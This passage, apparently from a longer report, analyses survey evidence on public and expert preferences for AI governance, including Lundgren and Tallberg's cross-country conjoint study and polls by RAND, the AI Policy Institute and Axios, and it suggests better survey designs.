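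Suppose people are choosing between two proposals for government rules, one national and focused on safety, the other international and focused on innovation. Someone who picks the first may like safety or dislike international rules, and a single choice isn't enough to tell which. But over roughly 128,000 choices, safety appears about equally often with each of the other features, so if people choose the safety proposals more often, safety must be the reason.

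People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and proposals aimed at innovation about 44%, a margin of 12 percentage points. This slightly understates the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs, and those pairs always come out even. When a safety proposal faced an innovation proposal, people chose safety roughly 61% of the time. The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large. In a direct contest, international rules would beat national ones by something like 53% to 47%.

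The pooled figures hide large differences between countries.

| Country | Aim | Who develops the rules | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | Safety, but not statistically significant | Governments | National |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
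| United Kingdom | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Governments | No clear preference |

The only countries whose people did not prefer international rules are the two whose agreement a treaty would need most. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this to trade and environmental politics, where people's views often reflect their country's competitive position. A simpler reason may also be that Brazilian law has little power over a laboratory in California, so a Brazilian may want international rules, while an American can hope that American law will be enough.

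The preference for international rules was stronger overall when the proposals were about war. Even then, Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules, and Americans showed no significant preference either way. This is discouraging for supporters of a treaty, but Americans' lack of a clear preference does not mean they oppose one. An American president who signed a treaty with strict safety rules might gain more support for the rules than he lost for signing a treaty.

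The phrase "international level" is also vague. A respondent might have imagined the UN, a club of democracies or a deal between the United States and China, which are rival positions. Lundgren and Tallberg chose simple wording so that people could compare the proposals quickly. That was sensible for a survey of the public, but it limits what the answers show about support for particular institutions.

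### Elites and everyone else

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 respondents who had none of these. Elites' preference for safety was weaker by 8.5 percentage points, and their preference for government over firms was stronger by about the same amount. The two groups did not differ significantly on national versus international rules.

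Differences between countries may explain part of this. Some 48% of the Indian sample and 35% of the Chinese sample had high incomes, compared with about 13% in Germany, Britain and the United States. The elite group therefore probably contains many Indians and Chinese, who had the weakest preference for safety. Chinese respondents also had the strongest preference for government. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned the comparison before collecting the data, and they describe it as exploratory.

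A hospital manager in Mumbai or a bank executive in Berlin would count among these elites, though neither has any more say over AI policy than other voters. So the group's answers cannot stand in for those of company heads or of the ministers and diplomats who would negotiate a treaty.

### How much the alternatives matter

In surveys of Americans, changing the question can easily produce a different majority. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,000 US adults by the research organisation RAND in March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale, 78% rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI at six or higher. RAND then asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems.

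The most common answer was "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues treat this as having no opinion, but people who distrust every institution on the list might also choose it. Of those who chose an option, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and companies. In their abstract, Sargent and colleagues call these the public's preferred forms of governance and do not mention "none of the above". Only the multinational partnership is international, and an American government working with American companies would fit the other option. The question was also about running AI systems, not regulating them.

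For each extra point respondents gave to the importance of monitoring, their odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" rose by about 23%. People who were more worried about Chinese leadership were more likely to choose the US government or private firms. Yet 72% of all respondents rated American leadership in AI at six or higher in importance, so many Americans evidently want their country to lead and would still trust a multinational body. A coalition of allies, among other arrangements, could satisfy both preferences.

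The AI Policy Institute, a US group that favours regulation, polled 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that voters preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban by 66% to 21%, but preferred the same ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. The ban would have stopped systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, which this report calls a conditional pause.

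A campaigner could truthfully report that 63% of voters chose the ban, and an opponent that only 21% did, but either figure would be misleading without the alternative voters were offered. The question that paired the ban with standards is the better guide to opinion while standards are an option. If Congress kept rejecting standards, the other question would become more relevant.

In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it, which is close to the first condition of the Statement on Superintelligence. But the poll offered no competing proposal, and many respondents may have thought that mandatory standards would meet the condition. In addition, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Such a switch would shut down a particular system, so the figure is not evidence of support for MIRI's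 much broader off switch.

Support was weaker for the proposal closest to international governance, coordinating with allies on standards, which 55% supported and 26% opposed. Among Democrats 55% supported it, as did 49% of Republicans, so if the overall figure is right, support must have been higher among independents than in either party.

Experts faced a more direct choice three years earlier. Axios' *Exclusive survey* covered 213 computer science professors at leading US universities in July and August 2023. Some 37% wanted a new federal agency to regulate AI, 22% preferred a global organisation or treaty, 16% preferred Congress, and only 3% chose the private sector. In total, 57% chose a US government institution, including 4% who chose the White House. Each professor could give only one answer, so someone who wanted a federal agency to enforce a treaty had to pick one or the other.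 The survey took place before the first AI safety summit and long before the break-ins of 2026, so it is a poor guide to what the same people want now.

### Do the answers fit the five questions?

Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as risky had a much stronger preference for safety, but their worry made less difference to whether they wanted governments or firms, or national or international rules. This suggests that views on AI don't fall on a single line from pausing to accelerating, because then the people most worried about AI would also be the most eager for international rules.

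Their general attitude to cooperation mattered more for that last choice. People willing to give up some sovereignty to solve global problems preferred international AI rules, while those unwilling showed almost no preference. Whether people leaned left or right made little difference to any of the three. The results support treating the size of the risk and the choice of institution as separate questions, at least for the public.

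There is much less evidence on the other three questions. RAND's finding about fear of China suggests that distrust of a rival affects which institutions people accept. IST's respondents split evenly over warning signs, which suggests that experts could disagree about when to act even if they agreed about the danger. On who may hold decisive power, CFR measured how concentrated respondents expect frontier AI to be, but not whether they would accept that concentration.

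The largest gap is that neither CFR's questionnaire nor Lundgren and Tallberg's proposals vary what other countries do, although most of the positions depend on it. A better survey would ask officials whether they would support a limit on training if China joined, and then whether they still would if inspectors could catch nine in ten secret projects, or only five in ten. An official who supports the limit at nine but not at five has a different position from one who rejects it at both, although both might answer "no" to a simple question about a treaty.

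The same conjoint method could do this by varying what proposals forbid, who enforces the rules, whether China and the United States both take part, how reliable the inspections are, and what event makes the limits binding. Researchers could then measure how much verification makes up for a rival's bad reputation, or test whether people who want a pause would accept a licensing agency as their second choice.

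It would also help to ask officials in Washington, Beijing and the capitals of countries without frontier companies the same questions. Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 2,036 people in China, but these were members of the public on an online panel, and some may have been careful about what they said because they live in a closed autocracy. Repeating a survey with the same respondents after a serious incident would show whether the experience changed their preferences. CFR, IST, RAND and the AI Policy Institute collected their 2025 and 2026 answers before the break-ins became public, so those answers are a good baseline for a repeat survey.
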